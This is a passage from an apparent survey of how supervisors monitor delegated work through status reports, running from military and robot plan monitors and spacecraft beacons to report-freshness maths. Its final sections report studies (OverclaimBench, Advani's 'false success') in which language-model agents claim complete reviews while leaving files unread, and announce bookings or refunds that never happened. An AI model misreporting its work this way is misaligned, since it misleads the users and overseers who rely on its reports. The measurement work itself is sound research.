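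The plan helps the program apply these rules by giving each unit its own area. The program normally warns of a friendly-fire risk only when one unit has entered another's area, because friendly units are often within range of each other's weapons and warning every time would overwhelm the commander.

The program cannot observe what the commander knows, so it keeps a record of past alerts and assumes the commander remembers the recent ones. After an alert about a friendly unit, it suppresses alerts of the same type about that unit for 120 seconds; for hostile forces, it does so for 90 seconds. Once an alert is more than 12 minutes old, the program assumes the commander may have forgotten it and no longer counts it as a reason to withhold a new one. It can also combine alerts about several subordinate units into one about the unit above them.

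The program can also require a problem to grow by a certain ratio before it repeats an alert. Suppose the commander sets this ratio at 2, and the squad never arrives. The alerts would come at these times:

| Squad's lateness | Reason for the alert |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | The squad has passed the default tolerance |
| 2½ minutes | The lateness has more than doubled, and the 120 seconds are over |
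| 5 minutes | The lateness has doubled |
| 10 minutes | The lateness has doubled |
| 20 minutes | The lateness has doubled |
| 32 minutes | The last alert is 12 minutes old |

The commander receives six alerts in about half an hour. Without these rules, a program that checked every second would have produced nearly 1,900.

Suppressing later alerts is a problem if the commander missed the first one, because the program treats every alert it has issued as noticed. The commander could avoid this by acknowledging each alert, but that would add to the workload the program is supposed to reduce.

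### The simulated battle

Wilkins and colleagues tested the Army version in two scenarios with a detailed military simulator. The main scenario covered 13.5 hours. The first 12 consisted of a few dozen scripted events, and the simulator ran in full only for the last 90 minutes.

In those 90 minutes, the network delivered more than 45,000 events, or about eight a second. The filter passed on 13,000 of them for comparison with the plan. The battalion commander's copy issued 78 alerts over the whole scenario. All but five came in the last 90 minutes, or about one every 74 seconds. A platoon commander received seven alerts, or one every 13 minutes.

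The program issued alerts within two seconds of receiving a report, faster than the five seconds its users had asked for. It could also keep up with the scenario at 10 to 20 times normal speed.

Wilkins and colleagues and their military experts reviewed the alerts and concluded that the program had caught every important situation, and that less than 10 per cent of its alerts were not worth issuing. None of these was a flash. They contrast this rate with a children's intensive care unit where 86 per cent of alarms were false. But the two figures measure different things, since an alert can be true and still not be worth a commander's attention.

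Wilkins and colleagues acknowledge that judging the value of an alert is subjective. The two main outside experts had collaborated on the project, so they may have shared its designers' view of what a commander needs. The evaluation included no comparison with commanders who had to read the reports themselves.

Most of the alerts concerned the enemy and not the progress of delegated work:

| Type of alert | Battalion | Company | Platoon |
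|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile forces near a unit | 33 | 19 | 6 |
| Hostile activity on a likely approach route | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| Friendly-fire risk | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Off schedule | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Out of position | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 78 | 36 | 7 |

Only 10 of these 121 alerts reported that a unit was off schedule or out of position. Across all types combined, less than 10 per cent of alerts were unwanted, but the rate could be much higher among those ten.

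The simulator supplied realistic positions, but many of the confirmations that tasks had started or ended came from scripts standing in for absent commanders. Wilkins and colleagues report no trial in which a leader confirmed a task that was not done, or in which the network lost a known share of the messages. Kaminka and colleagues, by contrast, hid a tenth of the messages from OVERSEER. The evaluation by Wilkins and colleagues therefore supports the claim that the program can quickly sort a large stream of accurate reports, but does not show how it would handle inaccurate ones.

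Two of its developers later worked on the problem of overloaded supervisors outside the Army. *Execution Monitoring and Replanning with Incremental and Collaborative Scheduling* (Wilkins, Smith and colleagues, 2005) describes a prototype assistant for Air Force staff who manage airlift flights.

### Robots that report twice a second

The Army version took several person-months to develop. Adapting it to robots took about one person-week, because the programmers could keep its overall structure and change only the inputs, the tasks and the tests. The robots patrolled an area and pursued intruders. Each had its own copy of the program, which advised both the robot's controller and a human supervisor.

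Each robot's copy read that robot's state directly from its sensors twice a second. It also received two *state messages* a second from each teammate, which gave the teammate's position, speed and orientation and the likely error in its sensors. In a team of three, each copy therefore handled at least six updates a second. It could treat them all in much the same way, but only the teammates' updates could be lost on the network.

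These messages can reveal more than heartbeats can. A robot stuck against a rock may keep sending messages on time, but its position stops changing. At each progress check, the program compared each robot's current position with its position at the last check. If the robot had not moved and had not reached the next point on its route, it might be stuck. If it was farther from that point than before, it might be going the wrong way.

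Both tests could raise false alarms. A robot turning around may be making progress without getting closer to its destination, and a robot may stop on purpose until its GPS receiver finds enough satellites. The program therefore allowed time for these manoeuvres and pauses before raising an alert.

If a robot sent nothing for five seconds, the program raised a "no status" alert. At two messages a second, that is about ten missing messages in a row. Even if the network lost one message in five at random, a healthy robot would trigger an alert only about once in ten weeks of continuous operation. An alert was therefore strong evidence of a real problem, but the problem could be in the robot's hardware, its software or the network.

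The human supervisors found these alerts useful because they took much longer to notice that a robot had stopped reporting without them. A commander could not apply the same five-second rule to a squad leader who reports by voice every ten minutes.

The right time to send an alert also depended on the recipient. When a robot lost sight of an intruder, its controller needed the alert at once so that it could turn the robot's sensors and search. The human supervisor needed an alert only if the search failed, so the program waited a set interval before sending one.

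Wilkins and colleagues tried the program in simulation, and then with two real robots that searched for and pursued two others. They report that it detected all the important situations, but they give no counts of correct or unwanted alerts. The robots' computers were slow, and only a fifth of their capacity was available for control and monitoring. If several state messages from the same robot were waiting, the program used only the latest.

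## 1998 to 2014: how few reports are enough

A robot on a local network can report twice a second, but a spacecraft far from Earth has to share a few large antennas with many other missions. By the late 1990s, NASA's Deep Space Network, which runs these antennas, had more requests for antenna time than it could easily meet. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) therefore looked for a much smaller routine report. They settled on four radio tones and tested them in 1999 on Deep Space One, the spacecraft that also carried the Remote Agent.

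### Four tones from Deep Space One

DeCoste, Finley and colleagues, in *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, describe the design. Instead of sending its measurements to Earth, the spacecraft would judge its own condition and transmit the tone that matched:

| Tone | Meaning | Example | When operators should make contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything is working as expected | All readings are within their limits | No need |
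| Interesting | Something has happened that is not urgent | A device has reset itself to clear an error | When convenient |
| Important | The spacecraft could deteriorate or lose data | The memory is nearly full | Within a certain time |
| Urgent | A critical component has failed and the spacecraft cannot recover by itself | The engine's steering mount is stuck | Immediately |

JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations* suggests deadlines of a month and a week for the two middle tones. A small antenna could pick up a tone, usually within 15 minutes. If the tone meant contact was needed, operators would book a large antenna and receive a summary. It would contain detailed readings from around each unusual event and occasional snapshots of everything else.

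DeCoste and colleagues compare a tone to a command from the spacecraft that tells operators how soon to get in touch. They warn against thinking of the tone as a small amount of data, because it would then be easy to argue for sending a little more.

Because the tones carried so little information, operators could not tell many situations apart. An "important" tone could mean that the memory was nearly full or that a minor piece of hardware had failed, and operators would not know which until they made contact. A "nominal" tone covered both a battery at its usual temperature and one just below its limit, so operators could not watch a problem develop.

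A missing tone was even more ambiguous. The tone system might be off, the antenna might not be facing Earth, or a fault might have stopped the spacecraft from transmitting. The cause could also be on the ground. During the trial, high winds and computer failures at the receiving station interrupted one session, and in another the spacecraft began transmitting before it had risen above the station's horizon.

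#### What the trial found

The ground station detected all four tones when engineers commanded the spacecraft to send them. In three further tests in April 1999, software on the spacecraft selected the tone, and the engineer at the detector did not know which to expect. The detector identified the tone each time, but all three tests used the "interesting" tone. Engineers also had to correct by hand for radio frequencies that differed from the predictions by several kilohertz.

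The trial did not test the most important message, the "urgent" tone, in a real emergency. The spacecraft was supposed to send it after meeting a fault it could not correct and putting itself into standby. The software for this was on board, but the team never enabled it.

Choosing the right tone proved harder than sending it. The software chose by comparing sensor readings with limits, but an error elsewhere in the spacecraft's software turned readings from 128 to 255 into negative numbers, so no limits could work for some sensors. A new version worked around this in June, but false alarms continued. For example, when the spacecraft turned to photograph asteroids for navigation, some temperatures left their normal range, as its engineers expected. The team then applied separate limits during such turns.

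A "nominal" tone is therefore only as reliable as the limits it is based on. An operator who had the full measurements might notice a wrong limit, but the tone gives no sign of one.

The mission did not rely on the tones during its main phase, so DeCoste and colleagues could only estimate the savings. They expected that in the next phase a half-hour tone session could replace a four-hour check each week, and that operators could skip every other eight-hour session. Antenna time per four weeks would fall from 48 hours to 18, and its cost from $29,198 to $10,950.

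Simple reports can also reduce risk if they are more frequent than the full reports they supplement. Deep Space One had an ion engine, which produces a weak thrust for weeks at a time. If the engine stopped just after a weekly session, operators might not find out until the next one. The spacecraft would miss its target if it lost more than a few weeks of thrust. A tone between sessions could cut the delay to a few days.

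### How quickly a report goes out of date

Even a true report describes a moment that has passed. The chance that it no longer holds depends on how often the status changes and how long ago the executor sent it. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked this out for search engines, which keep copies of web pages that may change at any time. If changes occur at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that a copy is out of date t hours after the last update is:

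1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose an executor reports every six minutes, or 0.1 hours, and its status changes once an hour on average. The supervisor's record is correct just after a report, but the chance that it is out of date is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 per cent, just before the next one. If the next report goes missing, the supervisor must rely on the old one for another six minutes, and the chance reaches 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18 per cent.

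The supervisor may care more about the average over time. Cho and Garcia-Molina show that a record is correct for a fraction (1 − e^(−r))/r of the time, where r is the average number of changes between reports. With reports every six minutes, r is 0.1 and the record is out of date 4.8 per cent of the time.

| Time between reports | Out of date just before the next report | Out of date on average | Just before the next report, if one has gone missing |
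|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 6 minutes | 9.5% | 4.8% | 18% |
| 15 minutes | 22% | 12% | 39% |
| 30 minutes | 39% | 21% | 63% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 37% | 86% |

When reports are frequent, doubling their number roughly halves the average. Losing a few does little harm. If the channel loses one report in ten at random, the average for reports sent every six minutes rises only from 4.8 to 5.8 per cent.

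Regular spacing helps too. If the same number of reports came at random times, the record would be out of date about 9 per cent of the time instead of 4.8, because some of the gaps would be long.

A supervisor with several executors also has to decide whose reports to request. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that it can be a mistake to ask most often about the status that changes most often. Suppose one executor's status changes once an hour, another's changes nine times an hour, and the channel has room for ten reports an hour. If the supervisor divides the reports in proportion, one to nine, each record is correct 63 per cent of the time. If each executor sends five, the slower record is correct 91 per cent of the time and the faster one 46 per cent, for a better average of 69 per cent. Reports on the fast-changing status go out of date so quickly that many of them are wasted.

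This average treats both records as equally important. If the fast-changing status belongs to a squad under fire, the commander may still want most reports from that squad.

The age of a report is by itself a poor guide to whether it is still correct. *Gossiping with Binary Freshness Metric* (2021) points out that if the source rarely changes, a receiver may have the latest information even after a long time without updates. In *Query-Based Sampling of Heterogeneous CTMCs* (2023), a monitor counts as synchronised whenever its estimate matches the source's current state. By this measure, an old report that a robot is charging becomes correct again if the robot leaves its charger and later returns.

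The formula also assumes that a change is equally likely at any moment. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that this assumption fitted pages from 270 websites over more than four months. It fits a 90-minute march less well, since the squad is very unlikely to arrive in the first six minutes and much more likely to arrive near the end.

### Reporting only when something changes

Most periodic reports repeat what the supervisor already has on record. An executor whose status changes once an hour but who reports every six minutes sends 240 messages a day to convey some 24 changes. The estimates for OVERSEER's team showed a similar gap, with about 50,000 reports if they were sent periodically and 2,000 if they were sent only when a status changed.

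Sending a report only on change removes the repetition, but it makes silence harder to interpret.

DeCoste and colleagues describe a plan of this kind for SIRTF, a space telescope. The telescope would transmit a tone only if it had a problem, and a ground station would listen every two hours instead of waiting for the normal contact every 12. But if no tone arrived, operators could not tell whether the telescope was fine or had a fault that prevented it from transmitting.

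Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 2 per cent chance that something has gone wrong with the telescope, and that half of all such problems also stop the transmitter. If the telescope sends a tone only when it needs help, silence lowers the chance of a problem from 2 per cent to about 1 per cent. If it sends a tone at every scheduled time, as Deep Space One was meant to, silence raises that chance, as it did when the squad missed its ten-minute reports.

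A common compromise is to report changes as they happen and to send a heartbeat after a long quiet period. The OPC Foundation, which publishes a communication standard for industrial equipment called OPC UA, specifies the following procedure:

1. The server, which supplies data about the equipment, checks at fixed intervals for anything new to report.
2. If there is something new, it sends a message with the next number in a sequence.
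3. If there is nothing new, it sends no message and counts the interval as empty.
4. After a set number of empty intervals in a row, it sends a "keep-alive" message, which contains the number that the next real report will have.

The supervisor can detect lost reports from the number in the keep-alive message. If the last report it received was number 6 and a keep-alive message then gives the next number as 8, report 7 must have been lost. The OPC Foundation's standard lets the supervisor ask for the missing report again.

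This matters because a lost report does more damage when an executor reports only on change. With periodic reports, the next one corrects the record, but if a report of a change is lost and no heartbeat follows, the record stays wrong until the next change, which may never come if the lost report was the final "done".

Here is a comparison for a status that changes once an hour on average, if the supervisor wants to learn of changes within a minute:

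| Method | Messages a day | Effect of one lost report | Time to notice a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report every minute | 1,440 | The record may be wrong for another minute | About a minute |
| A report on change | About 24 | The record stays wrong until the next change | No limit |
| A report on change, with a numbered heartbeat after 30 quiet minutes | About 60 | The supervisor can detect the loss within about 30 minutes | Up to about 30 minutes |

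The heartbeat thus provides most of the saving, but the supervisor responds to crashes more slowly. A supervisor who needs to detect them sooner can ask for more frequent heartbeats and has to set a timeout for them in the usual way.

A heartbeat does not always mean that nothing has changed. The OPC Foundation's rules let a client switch off reports while heartbeats (keep-alive messages) continue, so a supervisor who forgot about this setting could miss many changes in an executor's status while still receiving regular heartbeats.

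### When errors grow between reports

So far the supervisor's record has been either right or wrong. A record of a quantity, such as a position or the size of a fire, can be off by any amount, and the error may grow while the supervisor waits.

Suppose firefighters report the area of a forest fire every ten minutes, and the fire grows by a factor of *a* in that time. If the supervisor's estimate is wrong by one hectare and no report arrives, it will be wrong by *a* hectares after ten minutes, because the real and predicted areas both grow by the same factor. After *n* missing reports, the error is *aⁿ* hectares.

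Engineers often track such quantities with a Kalman filter. It predicts the next value from a model, then corrects the prediction when a measurement arrives, giving more weight to measurements that are more reliable. If no measurement arrives, it keeps the prediction. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, studied how often measurements must arrive for this to work. For a single quantity that grows by a factor a greater than 1 at each step, they showed that the expected squared error stays bounded only if each report arrives with a probability p above:

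1 − 1/a²

Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, gives a short derivation. In simplified form:

1. The chance that exactly n reports have gone missing since the last one arrived is p(1 − p)ⁿ.
2. By then, the squared error has grown by a factor of a²ⁿ.
3. The expected squared error is therefore proportional to the sum of p × [a²(1 − p)]ⁿ over all n.
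4. This sum is finite only if a²(1 − p) is less than 1, which means that p must be greater than 1 − 1/a².

If the fire grows by 20 per cent between reports, a is 1.2 and the threshold is 1 − 1/1.44, or about 31 per cent. The supervisor can lose two reports in three and still keep the expected squared error bounded. If the fire doubles, a is 2 and the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75 per cent, so the supervisor can't keep the error bounded if one report in three is lost.

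An arrival rate just above the threshold may still be too low. The next table gives the average squared error as a multiple of its value just after a report, if each report restores the same accuracy and the fire grows exactly as predicted.

| Chance that a report arrives | a = 1.2 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 4 |
| 76% | 1.2 | 19 |
| 50% | 1.8 | No limit |
| 32% | 15 | No limit |
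| 30% | No limit | No limit |

Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system with a growth factor of 1.25, for which the threshold is 36 per cent. They report that raising the arrival probability from 30 to 40 per cent reduced the estimation error roughly a thousandfold.

Censi questions how much the threshold means, because it depends on which average the supervisor uses. If the supervisor averages the size of the error instead of its square, the threshold falls to 1 − 1/a, which is 17 per cent for a = 1.2 and 50 per cent for a = 2. If the fire doubles between reports and 60 per cent of the reports arrive, the average size of the error is bounded but the average squared error is not.

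Rare runs of bad luck explain the difference. When 60 per cent of reports arrive, the chance of a run of at least ten losses at any given time is only about 1 in 10,000, but ten losses multiply the error by 1,024 and its square by more than a million. Most of the time the supervisor's estimate is reasonable whether the arrival rate is above or below the threshold. A supervisor has more reason to use the stricter figure if one enormous error would be a disaster.

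Both thresholds apply only when losses are independent, not when smoke or a ridge blocks several reports in a row. Sinopoli and colleagues also count a report as lost if it arrives too late to use. For systems with several related quantities, 1 − 1/a² (where a is now the largest growth factor) is in general only a lower bound on the threshold. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) gives the exact value for a wider range of systems.

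In many delegated tasks, uncertainty grows with time but does not multiply at each step, as with the position of a marching squad. This is the case a = 1, where the threshold is zero, so reports arriving at any steady rate, however low, keep the expected squared error bounded.

A status such as "under way" or "completed" is even easier to track. It can go out of date, but a record that wrongly shows a finished task as under way is no more wrong after an hour than after a minute. Suppose the squad on Golf repeats "At Golf" every six minutes and only 30 per cent of its messages get through. The commander will wait 14 minutes on average after the first attempt, but a message will almost certainly arrive eventually, and it will still be true if the squad has stayed on Golf. The delay may harm the second squad in the valley, but there is no arrival rate below which tracking fails.

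### Settling an earlier outcome from a later one

If tasks depend on each other, one report can also replace several missing ones. Suppose the squad has to cross a bridge to reach Golf, and the report of the crossing never arrives. If the commander later confirms that the squad is on Golf, the squad must have crossed the bridge.

The program Myers described for air campaigns could not reason in this way, because it waited for the outcome of each action in the order of the plan. *Monitoring the Execution of a Multi-Agent Plan* (Micalizio and Torasso, 2008) describes a method that can. Each agent in a team monitors its own actions but can observe only some of their results.

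Their earlier method required a verdict immediately after each action. The agent recorded a failure unless the observations proved that the action had worked, so it could treat a successful action as failed only because it had not seen the result. In the new method, which they call *weak commitment*, the agent records the outcome as pending and keeps a list of all the histories that fit its observations so far. Each new observation may rule out some of them.

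Their example involves robots that move blocks. Two robots together push a heavy block from its starting place to a halfway point, then from there to a target. Assume, for simplicity, that a failed push leaves the block where it was. The robots can't observe the result of the first push, so its outcome stays pending while they attempt the second. Three histories are possible:

| Push to the halfway point | Push to the target | Final position of the block |
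|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Succeeded | Target |
| Succeeded | Failed | Halfway point |
| Failed | Failed | Starting place |

The missing combination is a failed push to the halfway point followed by a successful push to the target. This is impossible because the block would not have been in the right place for the second push. If the robots observe the block at the target, only the top row is possible, so both pushes must have succeeded.

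If they observe only that the block is not at the target, the other two rows remain, and the method lists both pushes as possible causes. It also warns a third robot, which was due to stack another block on the heavy one, that its own action is at risk. Without the warning, that robot might wait forever.

The inference depends on the plan's description of what each action requires. If the squad could also have waded across the river, its arrival at Golf shows that it got across but not that it used the bridge. A commander who needs the bridge for vehicles would still have to ask about it.

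Leaving an outcome pending also delays the discovery of a failure. If the push to the halfway point failed, the robots find out only after wasting an attempt at the next push. This is better than a false alarm when the attempt takes little effort, but not when the next step could be fatal, such as jumping with a parachute that had not been packed.

#### Which results the agents must observe

The agents can't leave every outcome pending. Micalizio and Torasso require an immediate observation whenever an action achieves part of the team's final goal or provides something that another agent needs. They call these *target actions*, and five of the 13 actions in their example qualify. If the plan meets certain conditions, the outcome of a target action determines every pending outcome before it, and if there was no failure, the agent can then discard the old histories.

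This suggests that a supervisor with a limited channel should ask for a report at each handover between executors. A successful handover confirms the steps that led to it, so the supervisor learns more from these reports than from the same number spread over the steps in between.

Micalizio and Torasso tested the method on simulated robots in an office, with up to six agents and about 60 actions. Each agent needed 5 milliseconds of computing per time step on average and never more than 30. Its stored history covered three steps on average and five at most, so pending outcomes did not accumulate. These preliminary results show that the method is fast, but they do not measure how often its conclusions were correct.

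The 2008 version assumed that all agents act in step and that each action takes one unit of time. Micalizio and Torasso (2014), in *Cooperative Monitoring to Diagnose Multiagent Plans*, removed both assumptions and let an agent that cannot see the result of its own action learn it from a teammate. The number of messages grows only in proportion to the number of dependencies between different agents' actions in the plan.

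The agents share their observations rather than their conclusions. An agent with a partial view may reach a wrong conclusion, and teammates who accepted it would repeat the mistake. If they receive the observation, they can interpret it themselves.

The later version also separates an original failure from the failures it causes, so a repair can start with the cause. In experiments, Micalizio and Torasso found that the method could identify and explain failed actions even when agents could observe much less of their surroundings.

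They assume that observations may be incomplete but are always correct. If a faulty camera shows the block at the target when it has not moved, the method will mark both pushes as successful, including the one for which it had no separate evidence.

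## Language-model agents since 2023: reports of work that was not done

Since about 2023, developers have delegated work to agents built on large language models. A controlling program gives the model a task, then runs a loop in which the model calls a tool (to search files, for example, or change a booking) and the program returns the result so that the model can choose its next action. In many systems, the model's own output ends the loop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* compares this to making the model its own progress bar.

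Reports from these agents usually arrive promptly and intact, but their content may be false. When Kaminka and colleagues monitored their own team's messages in 2002, they could assume the content was true.

### How agents signal completion

The simplest signal that an agent has finished is a closing message describing what it did. Other agents call a function with a name such as "done", and the controlling program then stops. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* describes a simulated telecom task in which an agent had to bring a slow connection up to at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the agent called "done" and the program stopped with the fault still there.

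Programs that delegate to each other over a network can use a standard set of task states. Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this purpose in 2025, and version 1.0 dates from March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the protocol treats the executor as opaque. The supervisor has no access to the executor's tools, memory or plans, and receives only a task number, the task's states and its results. While the executor is active, the task is "submitted" or "working". It can pause to wait for input or authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. (A ninth state is a placeholder for an unspecified value.)

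The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has a similar feature for slow tools. The server that runs the tool returns a task number, and the agent keeps asking for the status until the work ends. The release of 28 July 2026 moved this feature from the experimental part of the standard to an extension (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Both protocols address many of the older problems of unreliable channels. A supervisor that misses an update can ask again. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension specification, a server must store a task durably before issuing its number, and the agent should save the number so that it can resume asking after a crash. An A2A executor can post updates to a web address that the supervisor has registered. The executor should retry failed deliveries, and the supervisor should expect duplicates.

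Neither protocol checks whether the work had its intended effect. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for programmers, defines "completed" to mean that the task finished successfully, but the executor decides when to send it. In a sample A2A agent that Ghumare reproduces, the code calls the underlying agent, forwards whatever text comes back, and then sends "completed". The task would be marked "completed" even if that text were "I could not find the booking".

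In MCP, a task can have the status "completed" even when its result is an error. Suppose an agent asks a tool to book a meeting room, and the tool returns an error because no room is free. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the task still counts as completed, with the error in its result. The specification reserves "failed" for errors in the protocol itself. A supervisor that reads only the status would record a booking that does not exist.

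### Reviews that left files unread

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduced OverclaimBench in September 2026. The test uses the record of an agent's tool calls to check whether the agent did the work it reported. Researchers at Tara Research and the Mila institute in Quebec gave agents five collections of files to review. The tasks were a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next round of work. The smallest collections had 100 files to cover and the largest had 519. Each collection fit within the proprietary models' context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

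The researchers tested 12 models, giving each 20 attempts at every task. Eight were proprietary models run in their developers' own command-line programs, and four were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs.

The researchers counted a file as touched if the results of the agent's tool calls contained at least one line unique to that file. A separate language model then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of touched files. The prompts asked the agents to state how they had scoped their reviews, so disclosing a gap was part of the task.

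| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| It missed files and disclosed this | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| It missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4 per cent were misleading because the agent either claimed to have covered everything or did not disclose the gap. The misleading share ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

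How misleading a model's reports appear depends partly on whether omissions count. Grok 4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 10 per cent of its incomplete runs, the lowest figure of any model, but in another 66 per cent it did not mention that the review was incomplete. A user who assumes that a review covers everything unless told otherwise would be wrong in both cases.

The test of reading was also lenient, since the researchers did not count a claim as false if the agent had skimmed a file instead of reading all of it. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8 per cent read less than half of the lines, and only 19.3 per cent of all runs read every line.

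#### Missed defects

The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. This let them test whether the unread files mattered:

| Type of run | Planted defects that the agent missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap disclosed | 76.8% |

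Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The main cause was unread evidence, not the false claim itself. Agents reported 83 per cent of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, and only 2 per cent of the others.

The agents that disclosed a gap missed the most defects, but their users had a reason to look further. A user who is falsely told that the work is complete may approve the release.

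Among agents that had not finished their review, those that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

These percentages apply to long reviews and probably overstate the problem for simpler work. The researchers chose large collections partly because smaller ones did not reliably produce false claims. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

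### When the executor delegates

Many agents can hand parts of a task to subagents, which work separately and report back. The main agent then becomes a supervisor itself, and its final report may rest on theirs. OverclaimBench tested delegation in another 1,200 runs with three Claude and three GPT models, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the rest.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
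|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reviews as a share of all runs | 46% | 31% |

Subagents made the reviews more thorough, and because fewer were incomplete, the number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183. But the number of runs in which an agent disclosed a gap also fell, from 66 to 12. A user who requires subagents will therefore get a better review on average, but will rarely be warned when it is incomplete.

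The type of misleading report also changed. Explicit claims of completeness fell from 60.5 to 50.3 per cent of incomplete reviews, while undisclosed gaps rose from about 20 to 44 per cent. This may be because the main agent has only the subagents' summaries and no list of the files they skipped. Anthropic acknowledges a related weakness in the system card for Claude Opus 5, its published account of the model's tests and known problems. The model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", as quoted in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*.

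### Failures that agents report as successes

An agent can also do some work, report success and leave the task undone. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this *false success*. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contains no record of this.

Advani measured how often agents claim success on tasks they have failed in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A program decides whether each task succeeded by comparing the final state of the environment with the correct one, regardless of what the agent reports. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight families of models, of which 1,730 had failed, and sorted the failures by their closing messages. Phrases such as "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted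 as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. A manual check of a sample of 200 failures from the two clear categories agreed with this sorting 91.5 per cent of the time.

| Type of task | Failures | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

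These percentages are shares of failed runs. False success occurred in about 10 per cent of all runs on airline and retail tasks and 0.4 per cent of all runs on telecom tasks.

In the telecom tasks, unlike the others, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state. An agent that reports a repair may be told at once that the phone still does not work. Advani suggests that this check discourages false success, but only as a hypothesis, because the benchmark has just one such set of tasks and the 3 per cent figure rests on 15 cases.

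The rate also varied widely between models, from 13 per cent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that it often used this reasoning to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

#### An explicit status field

Sorting by wording could distort the results, so Advani also examined AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. These agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Agents had written "success" in 75.8 per cent of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status.

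This figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and from only two of the four agent designs in the data. Advani excluded the other two designs because they wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome, so their status provided no evidence about the task.

False success made up a larger share of failures on AppWorld's easiest tasks (88 per cent) than on its hardest (70 per cent). It often followed a series of calls that only read information. For example, an agent might look through a list of songs and then report that it had changed a playlist.

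### What a completion report is worth

Advani's counts make it possible to work out how much a supervisor should learn from "done". Let s be the share of tasks that succeed and c the share of failures that the agent reports as successes. If the agent announces every success, the chance that a task is done after a completion report is:

s / (s + (1 − s) × c)

For example, 1,404 of the 1,797 airline tasks succeeded, so the chance that a task is done is 78 per cent before any report. About 177 of the 393 failures also ended in a claim of success. A completion report therefore raises the chance to 1,404 / (1,404 + 177), or 89 per cent.

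| Type of task | Before any report | After a completion report |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 78% | 89% |
| Retail | 78% | 88% |
| Telecom | 89% | Over 99% |

A report from an airline agent removes about half of the supervisor's doubt, and one from a telecom agent removes nearly all of it, but OVERSEER would have treated either report as proof.

The chance of at least one false report grows with the number of tasks. If ten airline tasks are all reported as done, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are done is about 30 per cent. For ten telecom tasks it is about 96 per cent.

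The calculation assumes that agents announce every success, which Advani did not measure. If they announced only 90 per cent of successes in airline tasks, the chance that a completion report was true would be only slightly lower, at 88 per cent. The assumption matters more when an agent's closing message does not claim success. Such a message proves that the task failed if agents announce every success, but leaves a 39 per cent chance that it succeeded if they announce 90 per cent. Counting ambiguous messages as claims of success would lower the chance that a completion report in an airline task was true to 85 per cent.

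A report of success is weaker evidence when the task is hard. Suppose an agent succeeds at 20 per cent of tasks of a difficult type and reports 45 per cent of its failures as successes. When it reports "done", the chance that it succeeded is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45), or 36 per cent, so the task is probably still not done. The two AppWorld designs always wrote "success", so c is 1 for them and the report does not change the estimate.

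### Progress reports during a task

A supervisor may also need to know where a task stands before it ends. *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, also from September 2026, tested whether agents report this accurately. It added one instruction to τ²-bench, requiring the agent to end each message to the customer with a tag for one of four stages: still gathering information, ready to act, some changes made but work remaining, or completed. The researchers determined the correct stage from the state of the environment before they looked at the tag. That state does not show whether an agent is still gathering information or ready to act, so they accepted either tag before the first action.

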